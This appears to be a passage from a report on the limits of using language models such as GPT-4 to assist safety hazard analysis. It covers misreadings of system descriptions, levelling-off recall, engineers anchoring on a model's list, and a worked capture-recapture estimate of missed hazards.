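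A single word in a description can also mislead a model. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) described an aircraft whose cabin air supply needs both air-conditioning packs, so losing either one causes a failure. GPT-4 repeatedly concluded that the supply would fail only if both packs did, apparently because the description said that "BOTH" needed to be working. It could correct the mistake when an analyst pointed it out, but the analyst had to know the answer already. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis of AI-based safety tools, includes the possibility that somebody tampers with a description to steer the results.

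Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests and may make fewer such mistakes, but even a very accurate model would not automatically be an independent second team. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), researchers prompted models up to four times to list the sensors and actuators in a specification. The share of correct items the models found rose quickly, then levelled off at about 92 per cent. Further prompts to the same model are likely to miss much of the same remainder, so treating those runs as separate teams would produce a large overlap and too low an estimate of missed hazards.

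Engineers can also lose their independence. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from a model's hazard list spend most of their time checking its entries and have less time to look for missing hazards. They may also doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if it is not on the list. Siddique bases this on research into how people use automation and has not tested it on safety teams, but Fischhoff's fault-tree experiments make it plausible.

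Reading the model's list first would also make the capture-recapture estimate too low. Suppose that, working separately, engineers would find 40 valid hazards and a model would find 30, with 15 in common. The estimated total would be 80. If the engineers read the model's list first and still list 40 hazards, but now share 28 with the model, the estimate falls to 43. Siddique proposes that people and the model work separately until a lead analyst combines their lists. The formula also requires them to work separately.
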